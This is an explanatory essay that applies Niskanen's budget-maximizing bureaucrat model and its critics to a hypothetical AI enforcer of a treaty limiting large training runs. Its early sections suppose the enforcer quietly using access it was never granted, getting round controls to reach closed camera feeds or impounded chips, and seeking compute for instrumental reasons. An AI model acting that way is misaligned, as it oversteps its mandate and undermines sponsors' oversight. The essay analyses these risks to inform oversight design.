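# Niskanen's Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat and the Origin of an AI Enforcer's Resource Demands

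## What is an AI enforcer, and what does it mean to ask where its demands come from?

An AI enforcer is an AI system, together with the institution around it, whose job is to detect and stop breaches of one narrow rule, such as a ban on nuclear tests or on training AI models above a certain size. Whoever sets up the enforcer gives it a mandate, which is a task and the limits within which to carry it out. The system could be very capable even though the rule it enforces is narrow. The definition includes the institution because software has no budget of its own, so people have to pay for it, house it, repair it and answer for it.

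Such an enforcer would need money, computing power, sensors and data, and it might well press for more of them every year. Critics have long complained that ordinary public agencies do the same. In 1968 the American economist William Niskanen turned that complaint into a formal model, in which agencies grow too large because the officials who run them want bigger budgets. Once an AI does much of the work, the officials are no longer the only possible source of the demands.

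### Who has proposed one, and why

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gave an early sketch of an AI enforcer. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. Such a machine could stay almost invisible in daily life and act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security. Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton would have the usual vices of large human bureaucracies, including a tendency to expand their own powers. He wrote that some singletons would have this tendency but others might not.

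An AI enforcer could be much weaker than a singleton, since it may answer to a body that can cut its funds or switch it off. The case for wanting one comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some future technology may make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something highly illegal, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest coordination problems between states, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. If mass destruction became easy, these conditions together would be fatal to civilization. General protection would come from far more effective preventive policing and far stronger global governance.

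Bostrom illustrated the policing with a deliberately extreme vignette in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review the suspicious cases and decide whether to send someone, so people still make most of the decisions. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns. He left open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such surveillance would be desirable on balance.

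More recent proposals concern AI itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction and that developers are not on track to make it safe. Their draft limits training runs, the long computations that set a model's parameters, by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). It bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, and requires prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They argue that compliance can be checked because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About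 AI Development* (2025) describes some practical tools for this, including a registry of chip production facilities and cameras that international inspectors would install inside data centers to catch anyone adding, removing or tampering with chips.

The treaty draft relies on human inspectors and intelligence agencies. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by contrast, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a deal between the two sides. Consensus-1 appears in forecasting fiction, but it is very close to an AI enforcer in the sense meant here. The same research group, the AI Futures Project, returned to cooperation between the two countries in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which their governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

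Nobody has built an AI enforcer on this scale, but the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein described several smaller, similar systems already in use in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, uses algorithms to screen 600 billion transactions a day, and autonomous systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. An international enforcer would need a treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. Governments are at most preparing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, and a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

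### An enforcer for large training runs

Suppose a group of states has signed a treaty much like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and has set up an international body that gives most of the checking to an AI. The mandate is to detect and stop large unlicensed AI training runs. Rozenshtein divides automated government work into collection, analysis and execution, and this AI does all three. It collects readings from sensors in data centers and entries from chip ownership records. It uses compute, the processing power of its own chips, to work out which facilities are running prohibited training. When it finds a breach, it orders a halt. Each year, the states that pay for this work receive a request for more compute, cameras at more sites and access to more records.

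Three roles matter in what follows. The sponsor sets the mandate and pays for the enforcer. In the treaty draft, the sponsor is the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which adopts the budget and can recall the Director-General. The operators are the people and organizations that run, maintain and speak for the enforcer day to day. The draft gives this work to a Coalition Technical Body under the Director-General, whose divisions include chip tracking and chip-use verification. In the example, the operators also include the engineers who maintain the AI and the company that supplies it. The third role is the AI itself, which the draft does not include.

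A resource demand is any pressure for more money, compute, sensors, data or access, whether or not the enforcer formally asks the council for it. The enforcer can make a yearly request, which the sponsor can read, argue about and refuse. It can also use what is already available, which is harder to notice. For example, the login that opens the chip register might also open an electricity company's meter data, and the AI might read the meters because nothing prevents it. Nobody has forbidden or approved this, and the council will learn of it only if someone goes through the logs. Finally, the enforcer can take resources without permission by getting around a control, for example to reach a camera feed that the data center's owner has closed to it, or to run its analysis on impounded chips. An official who wants a bigger budget mostly has to ask for it, but an AI with broad system access might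 do any of the three, so a year without requests would be weak evidence that it isn't demanding more resources.

### Finding the origin of a demand

The origin of a demand is the party or circumstance that, if changed while all else stayed the same, would make the demand disappear. This counterfactual definition is better than looking at who asked for the extra compute, because many people handle a request, and an AI that routinely drafts documents will draft this one too, even if someone else wants the compute.

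Suppose an AI enforcer requests 20 percent more compute this year. The company that rents it the compute also wrote its forecasting template, which assumes growth of 20 percent a year. If a different AI, equally good at spotting illicit runs, replaced the enforcer, it would make the same request. If the original AI stayed but the contract went to a firm that earns nothing from extra compute, the request would disappear. The demand therefore originates with the supplier, even though the AI wrote the request.

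A demand can also originate with the AI when a human makes it. In one such case, the Director-General sincerely asks the council for cameras at forty more sites because the AI has marked those sites as unresolved. This AI marks a site as unresolved whenever one more camera would change its estimate at all, which is nearly always. Another AI with the same detection rate would have closed most of those files, and the Director-General would have had no reason to make this request.

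Sometimes neither swap makes any difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster of chips worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. Their draft sets the line at the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that would have cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The line would have to drop to about five chips after one year and about two after the next. They also judge that a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to locate, while clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even an honest Director-General with an entirely indifferent AI would need a larger budget every year to enforce the same rule equally well, for as long as algorithms kept improving.

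The test is harder to apply when a demand may have more than one origin. If the supplier's template and the AI's habit of leaving files open would each have produced the same request, changing only one will not remove it, and the test has to change both to show that both were at work. If the request needed the two together, changing either removes it, and both count as origins. Often a change will reduce a demand without eliminating it, and the test then identifies the origin of the part that was removed. Nobody can rerun a budget year with a different AI and everything else unchanged, so the answer will usually be an estimate, based on trials of several systems on the same workload or on comparisons between similar bodies.

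One provision of the treaty draft shows how hard it can be to separate the operators from the circumstances as the origin of a demand. The Director-General may change the training thresholds or the size of the clusters under control immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. A Director-General could therefore enlarge the task and then truthfully claim to need more money to carry it out. The demand originates in the circumstances if a different Director-General facing the same facts would have made the same change, and in the operators otherwise.

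### Why the answer matters

An AI enforcer's demands could come from three sources. The first is the AI's own reasoning. It may seek more resources because they would help it reach its goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts for agents with almost any goal. The second is the operators, who may gain pay, standing or sales from a larger enforcer, or may simply believe in its work. The third is a change in the job itself, because the task has grown, the evaders have improved or the sponsor has widened the mandate. Bostrom's earlier paper allows that a machine might lack the bureaucrat's urge to expand. His later paper warns that a global governance institution, being so remote from the people it governs, may be more prone than a national government to agency problems, in which those who run an institution serve something other than the public interest. Both points could apply to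 the same enforcer if the people running the institution seek to expand it and the machine does not.

Each origin calls for a different remedy. If the demands come from the AI's reasoning, the sponsor has to change the AI's goal or its training, and restrict what it can access in the meantime. Refusing the yearly request would not be enough, because an AI with the same goal may take the compute without asking. If the demands come from the operators, retraining the AI won't help. The council would do better to change how it pays them, or to have someone with no stake in the result estimate the costs. If the task really has grown, the sponsor can pay, accept weaker enforcement or address the cause of the growth. Scher and colleagues propose the last of these, restricting AI research partly to keep algorithmic progress from outpacing monitoring.

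A council can do harm by misjudging a request in either direction. If it treats a genuine need as empire-building, the enforcer will miss training runs, and on the view that motivates the treaty, a single missed run could be catastrophic. If it grants every request, the same cameras and records could be used for other purposes. Bostrom acknowledged that even a surveillance system on standby brings a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Rozenshtein adds that scarce resources have always forced enforcers to choose which breaches to pursue, which left room for mercy and context. A budget large enough to catch every breach removes that constraint, even if the sponsor didn't intend it to.

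Niskanen's 1968 model is the place to start because it derives an agency's growth from what its head wants and what that person knows about costs that the sponsor does not, and we can look for both in an AI enforcer. We can also learn from half a century of debate over the model how easily an observer can blame the agency for growth that began elsewhere.

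## How does Niskanen's model lead to an oversized budget?

William Niskanen earned an economics doctorate at the University of Chicago, then worked as a policy analyst, mostly on defense, at the RAND Corporation, the Department of Defense and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The political scientist David Weimer, a former student, wrote in an obituary that the deficiencies Niskanen saw in those jobs prompted his work on bureaucracy. Economists at the time generally assumed that governments intervened selflessly to correct market failures. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) complained that nobody had a theory of what bureaucrats maximize. He wrote that specialists in public administration designed better structures and information systems for officials who, "for whatever reason, want to be efficient", but did not ask when officials would have a reason to be efficient.

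In *A Reassessment* (1996), Niskanen named Ludwig von Mises, Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs as economists who had written about bureaus before him, and noted that none of them had worked out what happens when a bureau and its political sponsor make a deal. He also recalled that the theory began with the observation that some of his best friends were civil servants. They were bright, hard-working and loyal to their organizations, unlike the selfless mandarins of the textbooks or the lazy officials of newspaper cartoons. He therefore looked for an explanation in their incentives rather than their characters.

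Niskanen expanded the paper into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the first to set out a formal theory of supply by bureaus. The book defines a bureau as a non-profit organization that gets at least part of its money from a periodic appropriation or grant (quoted in Conybeare, 1984, *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*). Nobody in a bureau may legally keep the difference between its revenue and its costs as personal income. Many private charities are bureaus under this definition, and so is an inspectorate funded by contributions from treaty states. By "bureaucrat" Niskanen meant only the senior official of a bureau with its own budget, and he did not intend the word as an insult.

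### What Niskanen assumed

The model's only decision-maker on the supply side is the head of the bureau, who seeks the largest total budget possible. Niskanen suggested that such a person might care about salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the bureau is to manage and to change. In 1968 he contended that all of these rise with the total budget, so a larger budget would give officials more of whatever mixture they value. According to *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995), his 1971 book treats the last two differently, because a big bureau is no easier to manage or change than a small one, though a growing budget makes both easier.

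The assumption that officials maximize their budgets can hold even for those who care little about money and strongly wish to serve the public, because a larger budget pays for the changes they want to make. Niskanen pointed out that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. This is weak evidence about motives, since legislatures may have given more money to bureaus whose work they already valued. He later changed his mind about what officials maximize, but the derivation below depends on the original assumption.

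The official can seek a larger budget only if it covers at least the minimum cost of the output that the sponsor expects in return. The head of a bureau cannot, for example, promise 500 inspections on a budget that pays for 300.

The terms of the exchange matter as much as the bureau's motive. A shopper who buys apples one at a time stops when the next apple is worth less than its price. The earlier apples were worth more than they cost, and the shopper keeps the difference, which economists call consumer surplus. But a bureau offers a whole year's program for a whole year's budget. Niskanen credited Tullock with the insight that this gives a bureau the same power as a monopoly that offers customers all or nothing. If the sponsor would rather pay the program's full value than go without it, the bureau can charge that much and leave no surplus. Niskanen applied this strictly only to "pure"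 bureaus such as the Department of Defense, unlike the Post Office and most universities and hospitals, which sell part of their output by the unit.

The offer works only if the sponsor is passive. Sandler's *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, a review of Niskanen's collected work on the subject, describes a sponsor that accepts or rejects the proposal without carefully monitoring the bureau or evaluating alternatives. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, say more bluntly that the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and the bureaucrat picks the combination he likes best. They doubt that any rational buyer would behave this way, and their model lets the legislature bargain.

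Finally, the sponsor does not know what the service costs. It buys only from this bureau, which sells only to it, so it has no rival's price to compare. The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains how an official would exploit this. The official finds the largest output the bureau can produce for slightly less than its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of every smaller output. The legislature might have preferred a smaller, cheaper program, but it sees only the exaggerated costs.

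### The derivation

Niskanen used straight lines for demand and marginal cost, which keeps the algebra short. Let Q be the bureau's output. The value of one more unit to the sponsor is

V = a − bQ

where a is the value of the very first unit and b is the rate at which the value falls as output grows. Adding up the value of every unit from zero to Q gives the value of the whole program. Because the exchange is all-or-nothing, this is also the largest budget that the sponsor will pay:

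B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

On the cost side, one more unit costs at least c + 2dQ, where c is the cost of the first unit and d governs how fast costs climb. The minimum total cost is therefore

TC = cQ + dQ²

An official who wants the largest B will keep expanding the program until one of two things happens. The money may run out, in the sense that the budget only just covers the cost. Setting B equal to TC and dividing both sides by Q gives a − (b/2)Q = c + dQ, and so

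Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

Alternatively, the sponsor may reach the point where it has no use for another unit. The value of the next unit, a − bQ, is then zero, which happens at

Q = a/b

Beyond that output the sponsor would pay less in total, so the official has no reason to produce more even if the bureau could afford to. The bureau therefore produces the smaller of these two quantities. Cost limits output in the first case, which Niskanen called "budget-constrained", and demand limits it in the second, which he called "demand-constrained". Demand becomes the limit once the sponsor values the service highly enough, with the switch at a = 2bc/(b − 2d). If costs climb so steeply that 2d is at least as large as b, cost is always the limit.

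Whether either output is too large depends on the standard of comparison. Miller and Moe use the output at which the value of one more unit equals its marginal cost, c + 2dQ. That output is (a − c)/(b + 2d), half of what the bureau produces when cost limits its output. Niskanen compared the bureau with a competitive industry, whose supply follows average cost, c + dQ, and which would produce (a − c)/(b + d). Conybeare agrees with Niskanen and calls the marginal-cost standard an error.

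Which standard is right depends on why costs rise. If a bureau bids up engineers' pay by hiring more of them, the extra pay is income to the engineers and no loss to society as a whole. If costs rise because each additional engineer gets less done, the loss is real and the stricter standard is right. The bureau is too large by either standard. When unit costs are constant (d = 0), the two standards coincide and a cost-bound bureau produces exactly twice the competitive output. This result is the source of the model's best-known claim, that a bureau may supply up to twice as much as a competitive industry and four times as much as a private monopoly.

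### A bureau that wastes nothing

Niskanen worked an example with a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. He gave no units, but we can think of the output as site inspections. The first inspection is worth about 200 to the sponsor, the hundredth about 100 and the two-hundredth nothing. Cost limits output to 166.7 inspections, because 2(200 − 75)/(1 + 0.5) = 166.7 is less than a/b = 200. The sponsor would pay at most 19,444 for that many inspections, which is also the least they could cost.

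A competitive industry facing the same demand and costs would carry out 100 inspections at a price of 100 each, for a total of 10,000. The bureau carries out two-thirds more inspections on a budget nearly twice as large.

The bureau spends all of that money on inspections and carries them out as cheaply as anyone could, so an auditor would find no idle staff or padded contracts. Miller and Moe call this internal efficiency. They distinguish it from social optimality, which means producing the amount at which value exceeds cost by the widest margin. The bureau's output is far from socially optimal. Going from 100 inspections to 166.7 adds 9,444 to the cost but only 4,444 to the value, and the last inspection costs 158 but is worth only 33.

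The sponsor pays for it anyway because the bureau offers the program only as a package. The early inspections are worth far more than they cost, and the bureau spends that surplus on the later ones. A well-informed sponsor would ask for 100 inspections, which would be worth 15,000 to it and cost 10,000. To prevent this, the official has to convince the sponsor that 100 inspections would cost at least 15,000, so that the smaller program looks no better than the larger one.

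Some of what the sponsor loses goes to the people who sell the bureau its inputs, such as specialized labor and equipment. As the bureau buys more, input prices rise, and these suppliers receive 3,472 more than the least they would have accepted. Under competition they would receive only 1,250 more, but the sponsor would also keep a surplus of 5,000. The total surplus is therefore 6,250 under competition and 3,472 under the bureau. Even a private monopoly, which would restrict output to 50 and charge 150 per inspection, would create a total surplus of about 4,690. Niskanen concluded that replacing a monopoly with a bureau solves no problems and serves only the owners of those inputs.

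### A bureau that also wastes money

Niskanen also plotted a case in which demand rises to a = 400 and everything else stays the same. The cost condition alone would now allow 433 inspections, but the sponsor has no use for more than 400, so demand sets the limit. The sponsor will pay up to 80,000 for 400 inspections. Their minimum cost is 75 × 400 + 0.25 × 400², or 70,000. The bureau therefore has 10,000 more than it needs, which Niskanen called "fat".

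| Supplier | a | Output | Total paid | Minimum cost | Buyer's surplus | Input suppliers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | 200 | 50 | 7,500 | 4,375 | 1,250 | 313 |
| Competitive industry | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Bureau, cost binds | 200 | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 | 3,472 |
| Competitive industry | 400 | 260 | 36,400 | 36,400 | 33,800 | 8,450 |
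| Bureau, demand binds | 400 | 400 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The official cannot use the spare 10,000 to produce more output that the sponsor will pay for, and cannot keep it as personal income. Returning it would reveal that the program costs less than the sponsor thought, and would shrink the budget the official is trying to enlarge. So the bureau spends it, for instance on staff it does not need. In Niskanen's account, such a bureau's only concern about costs is that they be high enough to use up the budget.

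An audit would be worthwhile here, since a careful analyst could show that the same 400 inspections could be done for 70,000. Niskanen warned that the analyst should expect no cooperation, because the bureau has no incentive to reveal its minimum costs or even to know them. The analyst could not work out these costs from past budgets either, because those record what the sponsor was willing to pay. An estimate would have to start from the staff and equipment the work requires, and their prices.

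Even if an audit succeeded completely and cut the 10,000, the bureau would still be too large. It would carry out 400 inspections where a competitive industry would carry out 260, and the last of the 400 would cost 275 and be worth nothing to the sponsor.

### What Niskanen predicted

The two cases helped explain why bureaus both try to cut costs and waste huge amounts of money, a puzzle that had intrigued Tullock. On Niskanen's account, an official cares about costs only when they limit the budget. Suppose that a = 200 and the cost of the first inspection, c, falls from 75 to 50. The bureau can then expand from 166.7 inspections to 200, and its budget rises from 19,444 to 20,000. If c falls further, to 25, output and budget stay the same and the bureau gains 5,000 of slack. Niskanen therefore expected new bureaus, and those facing rising costs, to be very cost-conscious, while older bureaus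 and those with rapidly rising demand "couldn't care less". A department with many products could economize on some while padding others.

Niskanen also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their bureaus' services. In the example, raising a from 200 to 210 adds about 2,160 to the budget, while raising it from 400 to 410 adds 4,050, so promotion increases the budget more when the bureau already has fat. The official also benefits if the sponsor stops weighing quantity against price. Niskanen thought this explained appeals to a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the country must meet whatever the cost. Suppliers of specialized inputs would join in, since they gain from a large bureau. Consumers would gradually lose interest in preserving the bureau, because it leaves them no surplus.

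Scholars have disagreed about whether the model explains government growth. James Buchanan, another founder of the field, credited the book in a memorial note for the Cato Institute with insight into the "apparently inexorable" expansion of government. He argued that creating an agency creates a permanent advocate for its budget, while taxpayers are too disorganized to resist. Conybeare objects that the theory concerns the level of spending and does not by itself explain growth. The 1968 paper supports Conybeare, since it describes its model as static. The bureau in the example produces 166.7 inspections every year as long as demand and costs stay the same.

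In Niskanen's model, a bureau's budget grows only when demand or costs change. If a rises by 10, the cost-bound bureau adds 13.3 inspections and a competitive industry adds 8, so Niskanen could predict that bureaus grow faster than they should when demand is rising. If an enforcer asked for 20 percent more every year while demand and costs stayed the same, there would have to be another explanation, such as a sponsor that only gradually revealed how much it would pay.

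Niskanen called his conclusions "serious charges" and admitted they were hard to test. The best test he could think of was to compare bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, or public hospitals with private ones. These comparisons were imperfect because possible competition might already be disciplining the bureau. For a sole supplier like the Department of Defense, he could suggest only comparisons with its own past or with similar bureaus elsewhere.

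### Public choice and the case for privatization

The model became a standard work of public choice, the school that assumes voters, politicians and officials are self-interested, as economists assume buyers and sellers are. Miller and Moe, among its sharpest critics, wrote in 1983 that it had shaped a decade of scholarly thinking about bureaucracy. Dollery and Hamburger judged in 1995 that it was probably still the mainstream position among American public choice theorists. It also reached a wider public. A former head of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, recalled in a letter to the Cato Institute that the institute published a short version in 1973 as *Bureaucracy: Servant or Master?*. He counted it among the ideas that influenced the writers of the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*.

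In 1968, Niskanen proposed three reforms, on condition that the tests did not refute the model. He was most interested in competition among bureaus, in which legislatures would let several bureaus offer the same service and move work towards those that did it best for the money. This might help because a sponsor with good alternatives will not pay much more for one bureau's first inspections than for its last, which makes the demand curve nearly flat. In the example, if b falls to 0.125 and a to 112.5, a competitive industry would still produce 100 inspections, but the bureau's output would drop from 166.7 to 120. Reformers usually did the opposite and merged bureaus with similar tasks, which Niskanen thought seemed "diabolically designed" to make the bureaus less efficient.

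Another proposal was to pay the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff more when they produced a given output on a smaller budget. This leaves the legislature to decide how much output it wants and directly addresses the official's motive for seeking a larger budget. The third was to keep public funding but contract the work out to profit-seeking firms, leaving little bureaucracy beyond the agencies that award and review the contracts. Niskanen acknowledged that both would require better measures of output than governments had. A sponsor that cannot count inspections, or tell a thorough one from a careless one, could easily end up rewarding officials or contractors for doing less.

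Advocates of privatization took up the argument. Miller and Moe call the model the "cornerstone" of a movement to replace monopoly bureaus with private contractors and competing suppliers. Niskanen wrote in 1996 that the policy conclusions drawn from this literature had inspired privatization experiments by American state and local governments and by Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain. Conybeare also connected the model with the sale of state companies, including British Aerospace and Cable and Wireless, and with similar plans in Canada and Australia. Conybeare wrote that if Niskanen was right, output should fall after privatization and society should be better off.

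The model fits some of these policies much better than others. An aircraft manufacturer or an airline sells to customers at a price, so it doesn't make the all-or-nothing bargain that the derivation depends on. The case for privatizing such a company has to rest on other grounds. Dollery and Hamburger found a similar mismatch in the research cited in support of the theory. In a well-known 1977 survey, Spann concluded that public producers were less efficient than private ones in most of the activities he covered, but many of those public producers earned their revenue from sales and were not bureaus. When Millward reviewed the same studies in 1982, he found that the differences in efficiency depended on whether the producer faced competition, not on who owned it.

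## Is the bureau or its sponsor responsible for the oversized budget?

Niskanen's bureau can overcharge only because its sponsor is passive. Miller and Moe objected that the model merges the bureau with the legislative committee that oversees it, which makes it impossible to tell which of them is to blame for the oversized budget. They kept the budget-maximizing official and the straight-line demand and costs, but gave the committee a strategy of its own.

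In one model, a committee pays the bureau a flat price for each unit of output, such as an inspection. Its members know that all their cost information comes from the bureau, so they settle on a price and a number of inspections without trying to work out the whole cost schedule. The result depends on which side has to reveal its terms first.

Miller and Moe's b is half of Niskanen's, because they write the value of the program as aQ − bQ² and he writes it as aQ − (b/2)Q². The formulas below use Niskanen's notation and his example, with a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. In Miller and Moe's notation, b would be 0.5.

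### What happens when the sponsor bargains

Under "demand-revealing" oversight, the committee first announces how many inspections it would buy at each price. To maximize the program's value minus its cost, it buys until the price equals the value of the next inspection, p = a − bQ. If the official sets a price of 120, the committee orders 80 inspections, and at a price of 80 it orders 120, so the budget is 9,600 either way. The official gets the largest budget, 10,000, by setting a price of 100, at which the committee orders 100 inspections and keeps a surplus of 5,000.

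Under "demand-concealing" oversight, the bureau discloses first. The committee keeps its valuation secret and asks the bureau how many inspections it would carry out at each price. At any given price, the official gets the largest budget by promising as many inspections as the money will cover, so the best reply is the bureau's true average cost, c + dQ. Exaggerating would be a gamble, because an official who doesn't know the committee's demand can't tell whether a higher quoted price would raise or shrink the budget. The committee then weighs value against true cost and orders (a − c)/(b + 2d), or 83.3 inspections. This is Miller and Moe's social optimum, half the output of Niskanen's bureau, even though the supplier is still a monopoly whose head wants the largest possible budget.

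Miller and Moe repeated the exercise with a profit-seeking contractor in place of the bureau. In Niskanen's example, their formulas give these results:

| Supplier and form of oversight | Inspections | Total paid | Sponsor's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau, all-or-nothing offer (Niskanen) | 166.7 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Bureau, sponsor reveals its demand | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Bureau, sponsor conceals its demand | 83.3 | 7,986 | 5,208 |
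| Contractor, sponsor reveals its demand | 50 | 7,500 | 1,250 |
| Contractor, sponsor conceals its demand | 62.5 | 6,641 | 3,906 |

The contractor produces too little in both cases because it profits by holding back output. A sponsor that bargains is therefore better off with the bureau, which weakens the case for privatization that others had built on Niskanen's model. Competition among bureaus works better because rival bids expose the true costs, which moves the result towards 83.3 even if the committee has revealed what it would pay.

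Real committees fall between these two extremes. The bureau learns more about what the committee values from each year's decision, and a single member who wants a bigger program can leak the rest. But the committee's membership and priorities change, and it decides what information the bureau must submit and when. Miller and Moe saw no reason to think the bureau usually wins.

Without the flat price, an official who knew the committee's valuation could report that every possible program costs exactly what it is worth to the committee, and output would return to 166.7. A committee can therefore protect itself with a crude rule, even if it knows nothing about the bureau's costs when it adopts the rule. Miller and Moe distrusted more sophisticated reforms, such as zero-based budgeting, because they thought these would force legislators to reveal their demand.

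Conybeare also concluded that the oversized bureau depends on its power to charge the sponsor the full value of every unit, and relayed a defense from Earl Thompson's 1973 review of Niskanen's book. When the bureau offers 166.7 inspections, the last one is worth only 33 to the sponsor. The sponsor can reply that it will pay 33 for each, or about 5,600 in total, which is far below their cost. The bureau would do better to offer 100. The sponsor can make this reply without knowing the bureau's costs, as long as it knows its own demand.

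A sponsor that bargains can even end up with too little output. In Niskanen's high-demand case (a = 400), if the sponsor pays a flat price per inspection, the official's budget is largest at 200 inspections for 200 each, or 40,000. Those inspections could be done for 25,000, and a competitive industry would carry out 260, so the bureau wastes money and still does too few. Conybeare adds that a sponsor ignores benefits to people outside its territory, which lowers its demand further. The states that pay for a treaty enforcer could make the same mistake, since the enforcer would also protect states that pay nothing.

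The sponsor might also check the bureau's costs itself. Banks (1989), in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing*, modeled a legislature that can pay for an audit to learn an agency's true costs. In one version, the legislature can accept the agency's request, reject it, or audit the agency and impose a budget equal to the true cost. In the other, it can also make a counteroffer. The legislature does best to accept a request when it expects an audit to save less than it costs. If an audit costs 500 and the legislature suspects padding of about 300, the padded request passes. Cheaper audits would leave less room for padding.

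### Who sits on the oversight committee

Late in his 1971 book, Niskanen gave a reason for assuming that the legislature is passive. The legislators who most want a program tend to get onto the committee that oversees it, and that committee offers the full legislature a yes-or-no vote. The committee wants a large program as much as the bureau does, so together they can get the legislature to pay the most it would accept.

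Miller and Moe built this into their model by dividing the legislature into three equal groups, each of which pays a third of the cost. In the extreme case, the group with the highest demand accounts for two-thirds of the total and runs the committee, the middle group accounts for the other third, and the last group has no demand. The committee needs the middle group's votes, and that group will approve any program worth at least its share of the cost. The bureau then produces 166.7 inspections whether or not the committee reveals its demand. Niskanen's result is therefore a special case of theirs. They doubted that it was common because studies of Congress had found appropriations committees to be frugal.

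Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature is mainly to blame for oversized government, but in their own model the bureau is also responsible. If a profit-seeking contractor replaces the bureau and the keen committee reveals its demand to it, output falls from 166.7 to 83.3. If the bureau stays and a representative committee replaces the keen one, output falls to 83.3 or 100. Either change removes most or all of the excess, so by the test of origin both are responsible. Miller and Moe could reply that the committee helps choose the supplier, and that a keen committee always prefers the bureau because it delivers more.

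The middle group can also keep a program below its proper size. If it accounts for only a fifth of the demand, it will approve no more than 60 inspections, and at an eighth it will approve none. A treaty body could be in this position if a few frightened states ran the oversight committee while lukewarm members held the deciding votes. Its operators would rightly ask for more money every year.

### What happens if the sponsor says no

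Niskanen assumes that a sponsor that rejects the bureau's all-or-nothing offer gets nothing. Usually some other budget takes effect, often last year's. In 1979, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built a model around this fallback, called the reversion budget. In their model, an official called the setter, who wants as much spending as possible, proposes a budget. Voters then choose between that proposal and a reversion budget that neither side can change.

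Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the reversion budget is $80 million, this voter will accept anything up to $120 million. If it is $40 million, the setter can get $160 million, and if it is zero, $200 million. The setter can therefore get a larger budget when the reversion budget is lower. The setter loses this power once the reversion budget is higher than the voter wants. If it is $110 million, for example, the voter will reject any increase and the budget will stay at $110 million.

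The reversion budget can also explain budget growth, which Niskanen's static model did not. Niskanen noted in his reassessment that if the reversion budget is a fixed sum of money, approved budgets will rise faster than inflation even when nobody wants more services. If prices rise by 10 percent, the voter in the example needs $110 million to buy the same services, but the reversion budget is still $80 million. The setter can now get $140 million, up 17 percent from $120 million. A rule that made last year's budget the fallback would prevent this increase, because the voter could keep the $120 million.

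Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) tested the model in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, using Oregon's school districts because they came unusually close to meeting its conditions. School officials proposed a budget, and local voters approved or rejected it. Officials who lost could try again a limited number of times in the same year. If no budget passed, the district received a reversion budget determined by the state constitution, which in many districts was too low to keep the schools open. Of 111 districts that voted in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Schools in some districts did close for several months, so the threat of closure was real.

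According to Niskanen, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher in districts where the reversion budget could not have kept the schools running than in districts where it could. Where the reversion budget was higher than voters wanted, spending stayed close to it. He thought this work, which also covered school districts in New York, was probably the strongest evidence for his general theory.

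Besides the threat of closure, school officials benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid. Ladha and colleagues found that many voters did not realize how much their district received from the state. These voters underestimated the reversion budget and approved local spending on top of money they didn't know about. But officials did not know exactly what voters wanted, so they could not reliably propose the largest budget that would win a majority. The data showed no sign that they learned from their defeats.

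Districts with low reversion budgets may have differed from the others in ways that affected spending, so a comparison between districts is not conclusive. A later change in Oregon's rules provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion budget as a threat to win approval for large budgets. The officials presumably wanted money as much as before, so the old rule was one cause of the high spending. Their own wishes were another, because a low reversion budget is useful only to someone who wants to spend more than the voters do.

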